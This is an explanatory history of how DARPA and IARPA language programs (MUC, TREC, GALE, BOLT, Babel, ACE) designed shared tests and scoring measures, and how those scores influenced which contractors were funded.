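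These figures cover testing but almost none of the research, so they do not show testing's share of a normal program's budget. As a rough example, if a funder paid each of seven teams 300,000 euros for a two-year round, a test at the French price would take about 7 percent of the total budget. The share would be higher for small research contracts or for a task that needed expensive new data. The dictation task alone used 100 hours of speech from 120 speakers and a text collection of 40 million words.

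Companies have little reason to bear this cost alone, because a good test also helps their competitors. In *An Economic View on Human Language Technology Evaluation*, Geoffrois (2008) analyzed the incentives to organize such tests and concluded that evaluation suited to scientific research needs strong support from research policy and public funding. Users pay part of the cost of data through the consortium's fees, but the consortium needed a DARPA grant to start, and government programs continued to commission much of its new material.

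### Tests for teams that DARPA did not pay

Even DARPA's speech tests included some volunteers. In a 1991 note, Wayne listed ten groups with DARPA money for spoken language research and added that AT&T took part in the tests voluntarily. Volunteers let a program manager see whether the funded teams are better than the rest of the field, and they cost the sponsor little because the test already exists. DARPA's programs on written language made much more use of volunteers.

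The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) began in 1987. A system had to read a report and fill in a database template with facts such as who did what, where and when. The 1989 test used Navy messages, and the 1991 test used news reports from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a government agency that monitored foreign media. DARPA funded eight groups in written language in 1991. Many other groups also took part in the conferences and workshops, and Wayne wrote that they greatly enriched the program.

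The word error rate does not work for this task, because a system may rightly ignore most of the words in a report. The evaluators used two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. If the correct template has ten facts and a system enters eight, of which six are right, its precision is 6/8, or 75 percent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent. A common way to combine the two is the F-measure, their harmonic mean:

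F = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

In this example, F is about 67 percent. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so the measure is hard to cheat. A system searching 10,000 documents, 100 of them relevant, can get perfect recall by returning all 10,000, but its precision would then be 1 percent and its F-measure only about 2 percent.

In 1991 DARPA started TIPSTER, a program that paid contractors to work on finding relevant documents and extracting facts from them. To test extraction, the program could use the Message Understanding Conferences. For document search, NIST and DARPA set up the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in 1992 and was open to teams from outside the program. Church and Hestness note that information retrieval researchers had shared test collections since the 1960s, so they were used to the idea of a common test.

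NIST could not prepare a complete answer key for TREC in advance, as it could for speech, because nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents for every query. It waited for the teams to submit their results, pooled the documents that each system had ranked highest, and had people judge only those. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant. The unfunded teams helped make the answer key more complete, because a greater variety of systems would find more of the relevant documents. A later system with a very different method may still find relevant documents that nobody has judged, which will lower its score.

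Open tests also tended to divide into separate tasks, because a larger group of participants has more varied interests. In 1995 the organizers of the sixth Message Understanding Conference added three narrower tasks, including finding the names of people and places. TREC split into parallel tracks, including one for searching audio recordings and later one for answering questions. A team could enter only the task that suited it. This attracted specialists but left fewer results from tasks that every team had done.

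Later sponsors often kept the main test for their contractors and had NIST run a public version alongside it. NIST's *Past Projects* lists several such pairs. DARPA's LORELEI program, on languages with little data, had a public counterpart called LoReHLT from 2016 to 2019. DARPA's MADCAT program, on translating images of foreign-language documents, had one called OpenHaRT. For IARPA's MATERIAL program, NIST ran a simplified annual test, open to all, on one part of the contractors' task. In 2020 that part was speech recognition for languages with little data, so outside teams could enter without building the search and summarization tools required of the contractors.

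## How did DARPA use scores to decide which contractors continued?

In 2005 DARPA started Global Autonomous Language Exploitation (GALE), a program to develop software that would translate Arabic and Mandarin Chinese speech and text into English almost instantly and pick out the facts an analyst had asked for. It hired three teams for up to five years, led by IBM, SRI International and BBN. DARPA would test the teams each year and could then drop the lowest-scoring team or end the program, as Bergstein (2006) reported for the Associated Press.

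DARPA seems to have used these powers sparingly. It kept all three teams after the first test. After the third, BBN's team planned more work on Chinese for the next phase, although it had missed three of its four Chinese translation targets.

### What a team stood to lose

DARPA (2005) priced the first phase of SRI's contract at $13.9 million and listed four twelve-month options worth $14.5 million to $15.2 million each. SRI would receive about $73.4 million if DARPA exercised them all, but four-fifths of that depended on decisions DARPA had yet to make. DARPA released only $8.7 million at first, which it expected to last until the end of May 2006, just before the first test.

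To exercise an option to continue the work, DARPA had to give SRI 30 days' written notice. The contract's text does not make any option depend on a score, though it incorporates SRI's proposal, which may have listed the targets. DARPA agreed to reimburse SRI's costs and pay a fixed fee, neither of which was tied to a score. A team that missed a target would still be paid for that year's work, though it could lose the next year's funding.

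The other two teams started with similar amounts. Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation (updated)* lists a $12.9 million agreement with IBM and a $9.5 million contract with BBN, both from November 2005.

Each team was a consortium, and SRI's had 15 companies and universities, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI International manages DARPA-funded project under GALE program* (2006). The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*, another version of Bergstein's article, describes how the three leaders signed up university laboratories in a frenzy of calls and e-mails. Dropping one team could have cut off a dozen or more research groups, including any whose own part of the system worked well. John Makhoul, who led BBN's team, called ejection "unthinkable" a few months before the first test.

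### Counting an editor's corrections

GALE's program manager, Joseph Olive, did not want to judge the teams by BLEU, the score that most translation researchers used. A computer calculates BLEU from the words and phrases that a machine translation shares with human translations of the same text. In *Language Research at DARPA*, a set of slides about the program, Olive called BLEU a great tool for research on systems of middling quality. But he objected that it was not sensitive to accuracy or comprehensibility, and that it favored statistical systems. A team that had built another kind of system could lose its funding because of that bias.

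GALE instead measured how much correction a translation needed. Human translators prepared a reference translation, and an adjudicator settled doubtful points, such as whether a phrase was an idiom. An editor then changed the machine's output until it was fluent English with the same meaning as the reference, which is how NIST's *Machine Translation Evaluation for GALE* (2010) defines the task. The editor had to make as few changes as possible. The result is:

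accuracy = 1 − (edits / words in the reference translation)

If an editor makes 25 edits to a passage whose reference translation has 100 words, the error rate is 25 percent and the accuracy is 75 percent.

The most detailed rules for this measure come from GALE's successor, Broad Operational Language Translation (BOLT). NIST's *BOLT Activity A Machine Translation Evaluation Plan for Phase 2* (2013) counts inserting, deleting or replacing a word, or moving a run of words, as one edit. For example, an editor can correct "arrived the minister yesterday" in one edit by moving "arrived" after "minister".

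This measure is more forgiving than the word error rate, because the machine does not have to use the same words as the reference. In an example from Olive's slides, the reference translation said that militants "carried out an assassination" in the city of Baquba. The machine wrote "had carried out the assassination", and the editor left that alone because it meant the same thing. But the machine also translated the city's name as "penalty" and made several other mistakes. The editor needed 11 edits for 33 words, so the sentence scored 67 percent.

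Like the word error rate, this count doesn't reflect how serious a mistake is. Naming the wrong city counted as one edit, the same as writing "the brothers" instead of "your brothers". Olive's slides mention a weighted version of the measure, but NIST gave every edit the same weight in BOLT.

Some editors also make more changes than necessary. NIST had two editors correct each BOLT translation and used the lower count for each sentence. Suppose two sentences have 20 words each. One editor makes 4 edits in the first and 8 in the second, while the other makes 6 and 5. Separately, their edits would give accuracy scores of 70 and 72.5 percent. NIST would add the lower counts, 4 and 5, and report 77.5 percent. Using the lower counts is reasonable for a measure that is supposed to find the fewest edits, but it makes a target of 75 percent easier to reach with two editors than with one.

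GALE had a separate measure for distillation, its name for finding the facts that answer an analyst's question. People with an ordinary search engine and plenty of time answered the same questions as the machine. Judges subtracted the number of irrelevant facts the machine returned from the number of relevant ones, then divided the result by the number of facts the people had found. If the people found 20 facts, and the machine returned 14 relevant and 4 irrelevant ones, the machine would score (14 − 4)/20, or 50 percent, which was the target for the first year.

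### The first test

In June 2006, the teams received the first test, hours of audio and dozens of documents, which they ran through their own software on the honor system. Bergstein gives BBN's translation scores. The starting points in this table are the levels Olive's slides give for technology available before GALE.

| Material | Starting point | First-year target | BBN's score |
|---|---|---|---|
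| Arabic text | 55% | 75% | 75.3% |
| Chinese text | 55% | 75% | 75.2% |
| Arabic speech | 35% | 65% | 69.4% |
| Mandarin speech | 35% | 65% | 67.1% |

For speech, the target meant cutting an editor's corrections from 65 per 100 words to 35 in one year. BBN did better than that, if the starting figures are right. Those figures are round numbers for both languages, and Bergstein calls the one for text an estimate, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the scores.

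BBN's margins on text were tiny. If a system's accuracy varied from document to document with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of its average on a 50-document test would be 10/√50, or 1.4 points. A system with a long-run accuracy of 74 percent would reach 75 percent about one time in four. A program manager who treated 75.2 as a pass and 74.8 as a failure would be relying heavily on luck.

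The first test also produced no obvious loser. IBM scored higher than BBN on Arabic text, and SRI scored higher in Mandarin. Unless one team trailed in everything, DARPA would have had to decide how much weight to give each language, and how much to give speech compared with text or distillation, before naming a worst team.

Three months later, DARPA announced that it would keep all three teams, which had already begun the second year's work in case they were continued. Bergstein reports that Olive and DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, decided that each team had made significant progress, a looser standard than meeting the numerical targets. Bergstein writes that the results "largely" met those targets, which suggests that some scores fell short, but he does not say whose.

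The wait was probably due in part to the measure, because people had to correct these translations by hand, whereas a computer can calculate a word error rate in minutes. In BOLT's second phase, NIST planned twelve weeks between the deadline for translations and the final scores. In GALE, the teams could keep working during the wait because the first phase had not ended. SRI's first phase ran until October 31, so DARPA had until about the beginning of October to give notice of another year.

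### Why the second year's rule was harder

For the second year, DARPA raised the accuracy targets and required teams to meet them on a high share of the documents, so a team could no longer make up for a bad translation with a good one. By the third year, the targets for speech were 85 percent accuracy on 85 percent of the Arabic material and 80 percent on 80 percent of the Mandarin, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*.

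Suppose a system translates ten documents of equal length, scoring 95 percent on five and 70 percent on the other five. Its average of 82.5 percent would meet a target of 80 percent on average. But it would fail a rule requiring 80 percent accuracy on 80 percent of documents, because eight of the ten must reach 80 percent and only five do. It would still fail if the team perfected the five better translations, which would raise the average to 85 percent. To pass, the team would have to raise three of the worse translations by ten points each.

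The average accuracy a team needs depends on how much its accuracy varies between documents. If accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a team needs an average of about 88 percent for 80 percent of documents to reach 80 percent accuracy, and about 95 percent to meet the Arabic target. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it needs averages of about 84 and 90 percent. These figures are rough because no document can score above 100 percent, but they show that a team could gain as much by making its system more consistent as by raising its average accuracy.

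Robinson, in *Soldiers Search Syntax*, gives the program's eventual goal as 85 to 95 percent accuracy in 90 to 95 percent of documents. Requiring consistency across documents was sensible, because an analyst who cannot read Arabic cannot tell which of ten translations is the bad one.

The rule also influenced the research. Makhoul (2010) reported to DARPA in *AGILE* that, after the third test, BBN's team studied the documents that had missed the targets and listed the problems that caused most of the errors. A target for the average score would have given the team less reason to concentrate on its worst documents.

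### Missed targets in the third phase

Speech Technology reports that for two years BBN met or exceeded the annual goals for newswire text and broadcast news. In the third phase, DARPA set separate targets for four kinds of material in each language: newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. BBN's team met all four in Arabic. In Chinese it met only the target for web text and, by Makhoul's account, came close on the others. It also met all the targets for distillation.

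Separate targets prevented a team from offsetting weak results on hard material with strong results on easy material. On the third-phase test, BBN's speech recognizer got 4.6 percent of the Chinese characters wrong in news broadcasts and 18.7 percent in conversations. But with eight targets for translation, even a good team had many chances to fail.

Makhoul says that his team's results were the best in both languages. If so, the other teams presumably missed most of the Chinese targets too, and a strict go/no-go rule would have forced DARPA to stop all its work on translating Chinese. Even the best team could fail because DARPA set the targets before anyone knew how hard the task would be. The target for Mandarin speech was lower than the one for Arabic, but still too high. Makhoul reports that human translators were also less accurate in Chinese than in Arabic, so part of the shortfall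 was probably due to the language.

Makhoul does not say how far short his team fell. A small shortfall could have been bad luck, which would have given a program manager reason to continue the work.

After the failure, Makhoul concluded that his team needed to put special effort into Chinese in the fourth phase. His report is the contractor's own account of its plans, so DARPA's later award is stronger evidence that BBN continued. UPI (2009) reported in July that DARPA had given BBN $14 million to continue its work on Arabic, but did not mention Chinese. DARPA may have cut back BBN's Chinese work because of the missed targets. Or it may have paid for the two languages separately, as it had the year before, when BBN received $13 million for Arabic in January and $5 million for Mandarin later. In either case, BBN stayed in the program after missing three targets.

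IBM also continued. Defense Industry Daily's *Rosetta By Any Other Name* describes a $9.7 million award that started IBM's fourth phase and included an option for a fifth. Speech Technology listed SRI as a participant in the third year, but the reports of the later awards to IBM and BBN do not mention it. They also do not mention DARPA dropping any team, or give grounds for doing so. SRI may have left after the third phase, or its later awards may have attracted less attention.

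DARPA did not use its power to end GALE early. NIST describes it as a five-year program, running from 2006 to 2011, with yearly tests. NIST does not say whether any team reached the final goal. Olive's slides list that goal as 95 percent accuracy, but UPI later reported it as at least 90 percent. DARPA may have lowered the goal, or the reporters may have simplified a target that had come to include both accuracy and consistency.

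### The programs before and after GALE

According to Olive's slides, two earlier DARPA programs improved the components that GALE would use. Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text (EARS) worked on speech recognition, and TIDES worked on foreign-language text. The slides do not give the targets for EARS or explain how DARPA decided which EARS contractors to keep, so they cannot show whether GALE was stricter. They do show that DARPA changed what it wanted to measure, since GALE was to test whole systems, from foreign speech to usable English, without scoring the steps in between.

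Testing the whole system gives a program manager a score that better reflects what a user would experience, but it makes a bad score harder to explain. In the first year, BBN's accuracy in Chinese was 75.2 percent for text and 67.1 percent for speech. Some of that gap must have come from the speech recognizer, which passed its mistakes on to the translation software. But people also speak less carefully than they write, so the gap alone does not show which part of the system needed work. BBN's team went on measuring its recognizers separately for its own purposes.

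BOLT, which ran from 2011 to 2015, moved from news to informal language. Its second-phase test used online discussions and text messages in Egyptian Arabic and Mandarin, and was open only to the two teams that DARPA was funding. NIST's test plan does not show whether BOLT had started with more teams, and it contains no pass mark or rule for continuing a team. DARPA could have set those in the contracts.

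Down-selection is less attractive to DARPA when a program has only two teams. If DARPA dropped the weaker team, it would have no other team to compare the remaining one with, and could judge it only against a fixed target.

BOLT's test was better than GALE's first one in a few ways. For online discussions, NIST used the same text in the first and second phases, so a team's score could not improve because the test was easier. NIST kept this text hidden from the teams except during the test, when they ran their own systems on it. Afterward, the teams had to deliver copies of those systems for NIST to install and check. A team could use outside training data only if DARPA approved and the other team received it too.

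Editing by hand limited how much NIST could test. It collected about 200,000 words for each language and type of text, but editors corrected the translations of only about 20,000. With two languages, two types of text, two teams and two editors for each translation, that still meant correcting about 320,000 words. Each team could enter only one system for editing. NIST scored any others with automatic measures such as BLEU, which it could easily apply to the whole collection.

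### Where the officials used their judgment

The go/no-go targets did not alone decide which contractors continued. BBN missed some and stayed in the program. Meeting the targets might not have been enough either, at least in some DARPA programs. In a notice for a program on manufacturing therapeutic proteins, DARPA told applicants that a team could complete a phase successfully and still not be selected for the next, and that the decision would depend partly on available funding. GALE's managers may not have used the same terms, but they had the same freedom with SRI, because its contract let DARPA decline an option.

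Olive and Tether also helped decide what counted as success. Olive's slides include a chart of minimum targets for each of the five years, but DARPA added the rule about the share of documents after seeing the first results. It could then choose the share, the accuracy and the kinds of material they applied to, so a team could not prepare for all five years by reading the original chart.

The scores did determine what the teams worked on. Once DARPA set a target for Chinese broadcast conversation, for example, BBN risked a visible failure if it neglected that material. Makhoul told Bergstein that the pressure increased after the first test, even though his team had just passed it.

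Officials could also consider whether anyone was using the software, which the accuracy targets did not measure. Olive's slides describe its use at US Central Command in May 2005, six months before the first GALE contracts. The command was receiving about 5,000 Arabic documents a week and sending only 300 of them to human translators. The software helped analysts sort the documents, although DARPA's figures put its text translations at only about 55 percent accurate. According to Robinson, military sites were using systems from BBN and IBM by the second year of GALE. BBN and IBM are also the two contractors known to have received money for later phases. This could be a coincidence, since SRI's later awards are uncertain, but a director who had to defend the program would have had good reason to keep teams whose software the military already used.

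## What did IARPA add to the method?

In two programs, IARPA made it hard for a team to do well by preparing for one particular test. Contractors in DARPA's GALE program knew from the start that they would be tested on Arabic and Mandarin, so they could spend five years on two languages. Intelligence agencies also need to handle languages that nobody has worked on, sometimes at short notice. Babel, a speech program IARPA started in 2012, tested its teams on a language revealed only weeks before the test. Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament IARPA began in 2011, used questions whose answers nobody could know yet.

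### A language revealed late

Babel's task was keyword search, in which an analyst types a word and the system finds where someone says it in a large collection of recorded speech. Mary Harper designed the program and was its first manager. *Babel Program*, her slides for the opening meeting, describes the problem of receiving thousands of hours of speech in a language that few analysts understand and for which no software exists. Building a system for a new language took months to years at the time.

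Gales, Knill and Ragni (2017), in *Low-Resource Speech Recognition and Keyword-Spotting*, date IARPA's Babel program from March 2012 to November 2016. They worked at Cambridge University, which belonged to IBM's team. In each of four funding periods, the teams spent about nine months developing methods on several practice languages, and NIST tested them on those languages. IARPA then announced a surprise language and gave the teams recordings of it. They had one to four weeks to build a system for it and another week to run the test.

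The language counts and build times below come from Harper's plan, and the data amounts and target scores come from Gales and colleagues. A perfect search would score 1.

| Period | Practice languages | Surprise language | Weeks to build | Hours of transcribed speech | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | Vietnamese (2013) | 4 | 60–80 | 0.3 |
| Option 1 | 5 | Tamil (2014) | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |
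| Option 2 | 6 | Swahili (2015) | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Option 3 | 7 | Georgian (2016) | 1 | 40–60 | 0.6 |

Pashto served twice, so Babel used 25 languages in all.

The surprise language tested whether a team's method worked on a language the team had not practiced on. A team that works on Turkish for nine months can study its errors and adjust its software until Turkish works, so a good score may show only that it has a good Turkish system. If the same team can build a working Tamil system in three weeks, it is much more likely to have a good general method. But each period had only one surprise language, which is a small sample of the world's 7,000 or so.

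The test needed strict rules about human help because a team could otherwise have hired Tamil speakers the day IARPA announced Tamil. NIST's *DRAFT KWS16 Keyword Search Evaluation Plan* (2016) prohibited anyone from listening to the test recordings or writing pronunciations by hand. Under some test conditions, a researcher already on the team who was not a native speaker could spend up to 12 working hours collecting facts about the language, such as a list of its prefixes, from public websites. The team had to disclose those websites to the other participants within a day of the announcement. IARPA also tried to avoid languages that team members spoke.

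As with some of DARPA's programs, NIST ran an open version of the test, called OpenKWS, for outside teams. These teams received the surprise language's recordings under a data license. In 2014 they could also practice on the previous year's Vietnamese test, but NIST released the correct transcripts to a team only after it had submitted its results.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Word error rate suits transcription, where every word matters. A search can fail in two ways. It can miss a place where someone says the keyword, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting the keyword where nobody said it. NIST combined the two in a measure called term-weighted value:

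term-weighted value = 1 − (P_miss + β × P_FA)

P_miss is the share of a keyword's occurrences that the system misses. P_FA is the number of false alarms divided by the difference between the number of seconds of speech and the number of times the keyword occurs. NIST averages both over all the keywords. A system that returns nothing scores 0, and one that returns many false alarms can score below 0.

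NIST calculated the weight β by assuming that a false alarm does a tenth as much harm as a correct hit does good, and that a keyword has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given second. This gives β = 0.1 × (1/0.0001 − 1) = 999.9.

The weight β has to be large because false alarms have so many chances to occur. In ten hours of speech, or 36,000 seconds, a system that raises a false alarm in one second out of a thousand will produce 36 for each keyword, while a keyword of the assumed frequency occurs three or four times. An analyst would have to listen to all 36 useless clips. Those false alarms would lower the score by only 0.001 if β were 1, but at 999.9 they lower it by about 1, which leaves a score of about zero even if the system finds every occurrence of the keyword.

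Suppose NIST tests a system on ten hours of speech with two keywords, "market" and "grasshopper". People say "market" ten times. The system finds seven of these and raises four false alarms, so P_miss is 0.3 and P_FA is 4/35,990. The score for "market" is 1 − (0.3 + 0.11), or 0.59. Someone says "grasshopper" once and the system misses it, so the score for "grasshopper" is 0. The average of the two scores is 0.29, just under Babel's first target, although the system finds seven of the eleven occurrences. If it also found "grasshopper", the average would be 0.79.

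A rare word therefore counts as much as a common one. Harper wanted this because analysts often care about unlikely words. But NIST left out any keyword that nobody said in the test recordings, so false alarms for such a word don't lower the score, even though they would still waste an analyst's time.

Teams also had to choose beforehand a cutoff for which possible matches their systems would report. The official score, actual term-weighted value, used that cutoff. Researchers often publish the maximum term-weighted value instead, which uses whichever cutoff gives the best score. The official score is the better guide to practical use, since an analyst searching new recordings cannot know the best cutoff in advance.

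### Babel's targets and teams

IARPA had evidence that its first target was achievable. Harper said in a talk that she set it at about 0.3 because earlier systems had scored roughly that in a 2006 evaluation that included Mandarin. The target was also about three times the score of simpler phonetic methods. She thought it extremely important not to start with an impossible target.

Harper planned to keep the target at 0.3 for the whole program while giving teams less transcribed speech and less time each year, so progress would mean getting the same score with fewer resources. This plan suits a funder that already knows what score is useful and cares about speed and cost. But by the last period IARPA had doubled the target to 0.6 and added a 50 percent limit on word error. It also gave the teams far more transcribed speech than in the third period, so the higher target does not mean the task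 had become twice as hard.

How hard a fixed target is to meet also depends heavily on the language. Gales and colleagues built systems with the same design for many of Babel's languages, and the scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, including 0.286 for Igbo, 0.414 for Mongolian and 0.596 for Georgian. With that design, a team would have almost met the final target on Georgian, the language IARPA chose, but would have reached less than half of it on Igbo. The comparison between teams was still fair, but a program manager who told overseers that a team had met the target would have been reporting a result that depended partly on the choice of Georgian.

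IARPA dealt with this problem by having reference systems built as baselines. Trmal, Wiesner and colleagues (2017) report in *The Kaldi OpenKWS System* that their baseline scored 0.70 in the 2016 test, easily passing the target of 0.6, with a word error rate of 38 percent. It used a single speech recognizer, while strong entries usually combined several. The Cambridge researchers reported that their best combination for IBM's team scored about 0.75 on Georgian. That is well above the target but only modestly above the baseline, which was available to every participant as open-source software.

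Four teams started the program, led by BBN, IBM, Carnegie Mellon and the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. Carl Rubino, who took over from Harper as Babel's program manager, writes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages* that IARPA used the scores to determine "the status of each team". BBN's and IBM's teams were still working in the final period, while the other two seem to have left by then. Low scores probably ended those two teams' funding, but this is not certain, because Rubino does not name any team that IARPA dropped or say what score would have led it to drop one.

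### The test and evaluation team

NIST did most of the testing work in DARPA's early speech program. IARPA divided this work among several organizations, which it called the test and evaluation team. In IARPA's Babel program, a company recorded about 2,000 speakers of each language in a country where it is widely spoken. The Center for Advanced Study of Language, a government-sponsored center at the University of Maryland, advised on languages and checked the data. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which had been a contractor in DARPA's tests in the 1980s, divided the recordings into training, development and test sets. NIST designed and scored the tests, and the nonprofit MITRE coordinated deliveries.

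IARPA kept control of the recordings. When a prospective bidder asked whether it could collect data from more languages, IARPA replied in *Babel BAA Questions* (2011) that it would not pay for new audio beyond what the program provided. As in Resource Management, this prevented a team from winning by buying more data.

Michael Maxwell, a linguist at the Maryland center, described the team's work from the inside in *The Role of Test and Evaluation in Social and Behavioral Sciences*. He said that test teams spend a great deal of time on evaluation because "performers may be de-selected on this basis" and because the program's own survival can depend on it. He wanted IARPA and DARPA to give such teams more responsibilities and always to include a university-affiliated center. His employer stood to gain from this advice, but his examples show why running a fair test takes specialists.

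Choosing the languages was one such job. The center wanted variety so that no single technique would work for every language. It included languages with and without tones, languages that add many endings to a word and others that add none, and several writing systems. Harper also had to consider the quality of telephone connections, whether enough people could transcribe the language, and whether the region was stable enough to record in safely.

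Another job was to make the transcripts consistent. Pashto writers use some letters interchangeably, so two transcribers may spell the same spoken word differently. NIST judged whether a keyword was present only by the spelling in the transcript. If the keyword list had one spelling and the transcript had another, a system that correctly recognized the word would be given a false alarm. The test team can prevent this by replacing all the interchangeable letters with one, but this also erases some real differences between words. Someone who knows both Pashto and the purpose of the test has to decide which error is worse.

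Maxwell's main regret about Babel is that it did little to explain why systems scored much better in some languages than in others. The differences did not obviously follow the features that linguists had used to choose the languages, such as the complexity of word endings. An explanation would have helped an agency predict how much a system for a new language would cost. According to Maxwell, Babel had money for only very preliminary research on this, so "an important opportunity was unfortunately missed".

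The contractors did some of this analysis themselves. Rubino lists several measures that seemed to correlate with scores, including speaking rate, word length and how well the transcribers agreed with one another. Gales and colleagues tried many such measures and found that most did not work. Their best predictor was a crude recognizer's error rate on individual letters. It predicted 0.599 for Georgian, which scored 0.596, but only 0.288 for Mongolian, which scored 0.414. An agency must collect the data and build the crude recognizer before using this predictor, so it cannot use it to estimate what a language will cost until it has paid for much of the work.

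In its next language program, MATERIAL, which started in 2017, IARPA gave teams more opportunity to diagnose their systems' errors. The systems searched foreign speech and text using English queries. The test team prepared a hidden test set for scoring and a separate set of documents with full translations, which the teams could study closely to find out where their systems had gone wrong.

### Forecasts of world events

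In ACE, teams had to estimate the probability of political and economic events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. IARPA could compare the forecasts with what happened, whereas its language data took a great deal of work to make and check. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-led the winning team, and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the tournament in *Superforecasting* (2015). From September 2011 to June 2015, each team had to send IARPA its forecasts every morning.

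IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (forecast probability − outcome)²

The sum covers every possible answer to the question. The outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance of happening, and so a 20 percent chance of not happening, scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if it happens and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5 whatever happens.

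Under this rule, forecasters who exaggerate their confidence get worse scores on average. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.18 if it happens and 0.98 if it does not, for an average of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. A forecaster who says 100 percent will score 0 if it happens and 2 if it does not, for an average of 0.6. A funder needs a rule with this property because contractors who depend on the score would otherwise have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

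The daily forecasts also rewarded teams for being right early. If a question is open for 100 days and the event happens at the end, a team that says 50 percent for ten days and 90 percent after that gets an average score of 0.07, while a team that makes the same change after 50 days gets 0.26.

A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because some years' questions are easier than others. It is easy to score well, for example, on whether a stable government will fall next week. IARPA recruited a control group of ordinary forecasters to answer the same questions and used their combined forecast as the baseline. Tetlock and Gardner write that teams had to beat it by 20 percent in the first year, rising to 50 percent in the fourth. If the control group's score were 0.40, the first target would be 0.32 and the last would be 0.20. Babel's target, by contrast, was 0.6 regardless of how easy the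 language was.

### The Good Judgment Project

Five university-based teams entered ACE. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, was based at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley. Its competitors included groups at George Mason University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tetlock and Gardner report that Good Judgment beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year, already passing the fourth-year target, and by 78 percent in the second. They also report that it beat the other university teams by 30 to 70 percent.

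Good Judgment recruited thousands of volunteers and gave more weight to forecasts from those with good records. It also pushed the weighted average closer to 0 or 100 percent. If many people with different information each say 70 percent, their information together justifies more confidence than any one of them has, so the team might report 85 percent. After the first year, the team put its best forecasters together in small groups. These were the "superforecasters" of the book's title.

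The team also ran experiments inside the tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers, Lyle Ungar and colleagues describe randomly assigning volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. IARPA could therefore learn something about why its best team was winning, which DARPA could not do with Harpy in 1976. The team's experimental design made this possible, because the five teams' scores alone could not have separated the effect of training from the effect of better volunteers.

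Tetlock and Gardner, writing from the winning side, say that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years because Good Judgment was so far ahead. That decision is at least easier to defend than one based on the first GALE test, where no team trailed in everything. Luck matters in forecasting too, especially when several questions depend on the same war or election, but it is unlikely to explain leads this large in two successive years.

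IARPA continued to fund at least one approach that had lost in ACE. George Mason's group, which lost to Good Judgment on politics, had built a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as probabilities. In its version, a bet on one question could also change the estimates for related questions. The group continued this work with IARPA money in SciCast, a market for questions about science and technology, where it could show whether its method suited another subject.

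The control group also made it easier to drop competitors than it was in BOLT, which had two teams. A funder with a control group can keep a single team and still check each year whether that team does better than the ordinary alternative.

### Making a test that nobody can see

Nobody could leak ACE's answers, because they did not exist when the teams made their forecasts. Babel's answers were already on government computers as transcripts, and IARPA had to keep both the transcripts and the name of the next surprise language secret from teams whose funding could depend on them. IARPA could also use each surprise language only once. After the 2014 test, every team knew about Tamil, so IARPA had to pay for recordings in another language.

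Evaluating forecasts of future events also takes work, because somebody has to write questions with clear answers and decide what happened. Maxwell's center also worked on Mercury, an IARPA program that predicted political crises, disease outbreaks and terrorist activity from intercepted communications. The evaluators had to extract accurate records of actual events from news reports before they could compare the predictions with them. Maxwell says this process was still improving while the program was under way.

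The biggest difference is whether researchers can reuse an old test. Rubino says that IARPA released Babel's training data, and a researcher with a new method can still try it on Tamil and compare the result with earlier ones. A new forecasting method cannot be tested fairly on ACE's questions, because anyone who designs it now already knows how the events of 2011 to 2015 turned out. Researchers need to write new questions and wait for the outcomes. The wait also limits what a program can test. IARPA had to score its teams every year, so it could use only events that would be settled within months.

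## Did test scores persuade the people who control budgets?

Test scores gave program managers a good argument with their overseers, but there is little direct evidence that scores decided a program's budget. People who worked in DARPA's language programs remember the tests as essential to their funding. Yet in 2003, when Congress closed the DARPA office that ran two of Charles Wayne's programs, it spared both for reasons unrelated to scores.

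### Finding buyers

Kenneth Church credits Wayne with most of the nearly continuous funding that speech and language research enjoyed for three decades. He compares funding agencies to real estate agents, who bring buyers and sellers together but never own the house. The sellers are researchers, and the buyers are government offices that need the research. Church thinks a program manager can easily find good research to sell but has trouble finding someone in government who wants it. Many government projects last only about five years, so a manager has to keep finding buyers.

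According to Church, common tests helped Wayne in two ways. An independent evaluator reassured buyers who had heard Pierce's charge of deceit, and charts of falling error rates showed them progress over time. But Church also describes Wayne as an unusually good salesman who quietly found out where everyone stood on a question and so knew before others what would succeed. The long run of funding therefore can't show how much the tests contributed, because the same programs also had Wayne's salesmanship.

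In 2002, Wayne was managing TIDES and EARS, the programs on foreign-language text and speech recognition that preceded GALE. He began his talk that year, *Human Language Technology*, by saying that the government had far more foreign speech and text than its few linguists could examine. He then described people already using the software. Units deployed overseas, for example, handled accented English and Arabic and, he said, made the work eight to ten times as fast. He left evaluation until the end and gave it two paragraphs.

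Wayne quoted error rates for EARS. Systems got 15 to 30 percent of words wrong in broadcasts and 25 to 50 percent in conversations, and he wanted to reduce both to between 5 and 10 percent. The high error rates supported his case because, he explained, they made it impossible for software to translate or summarize speech. For TIDES, he gave no scores and spoke of "solid progress".

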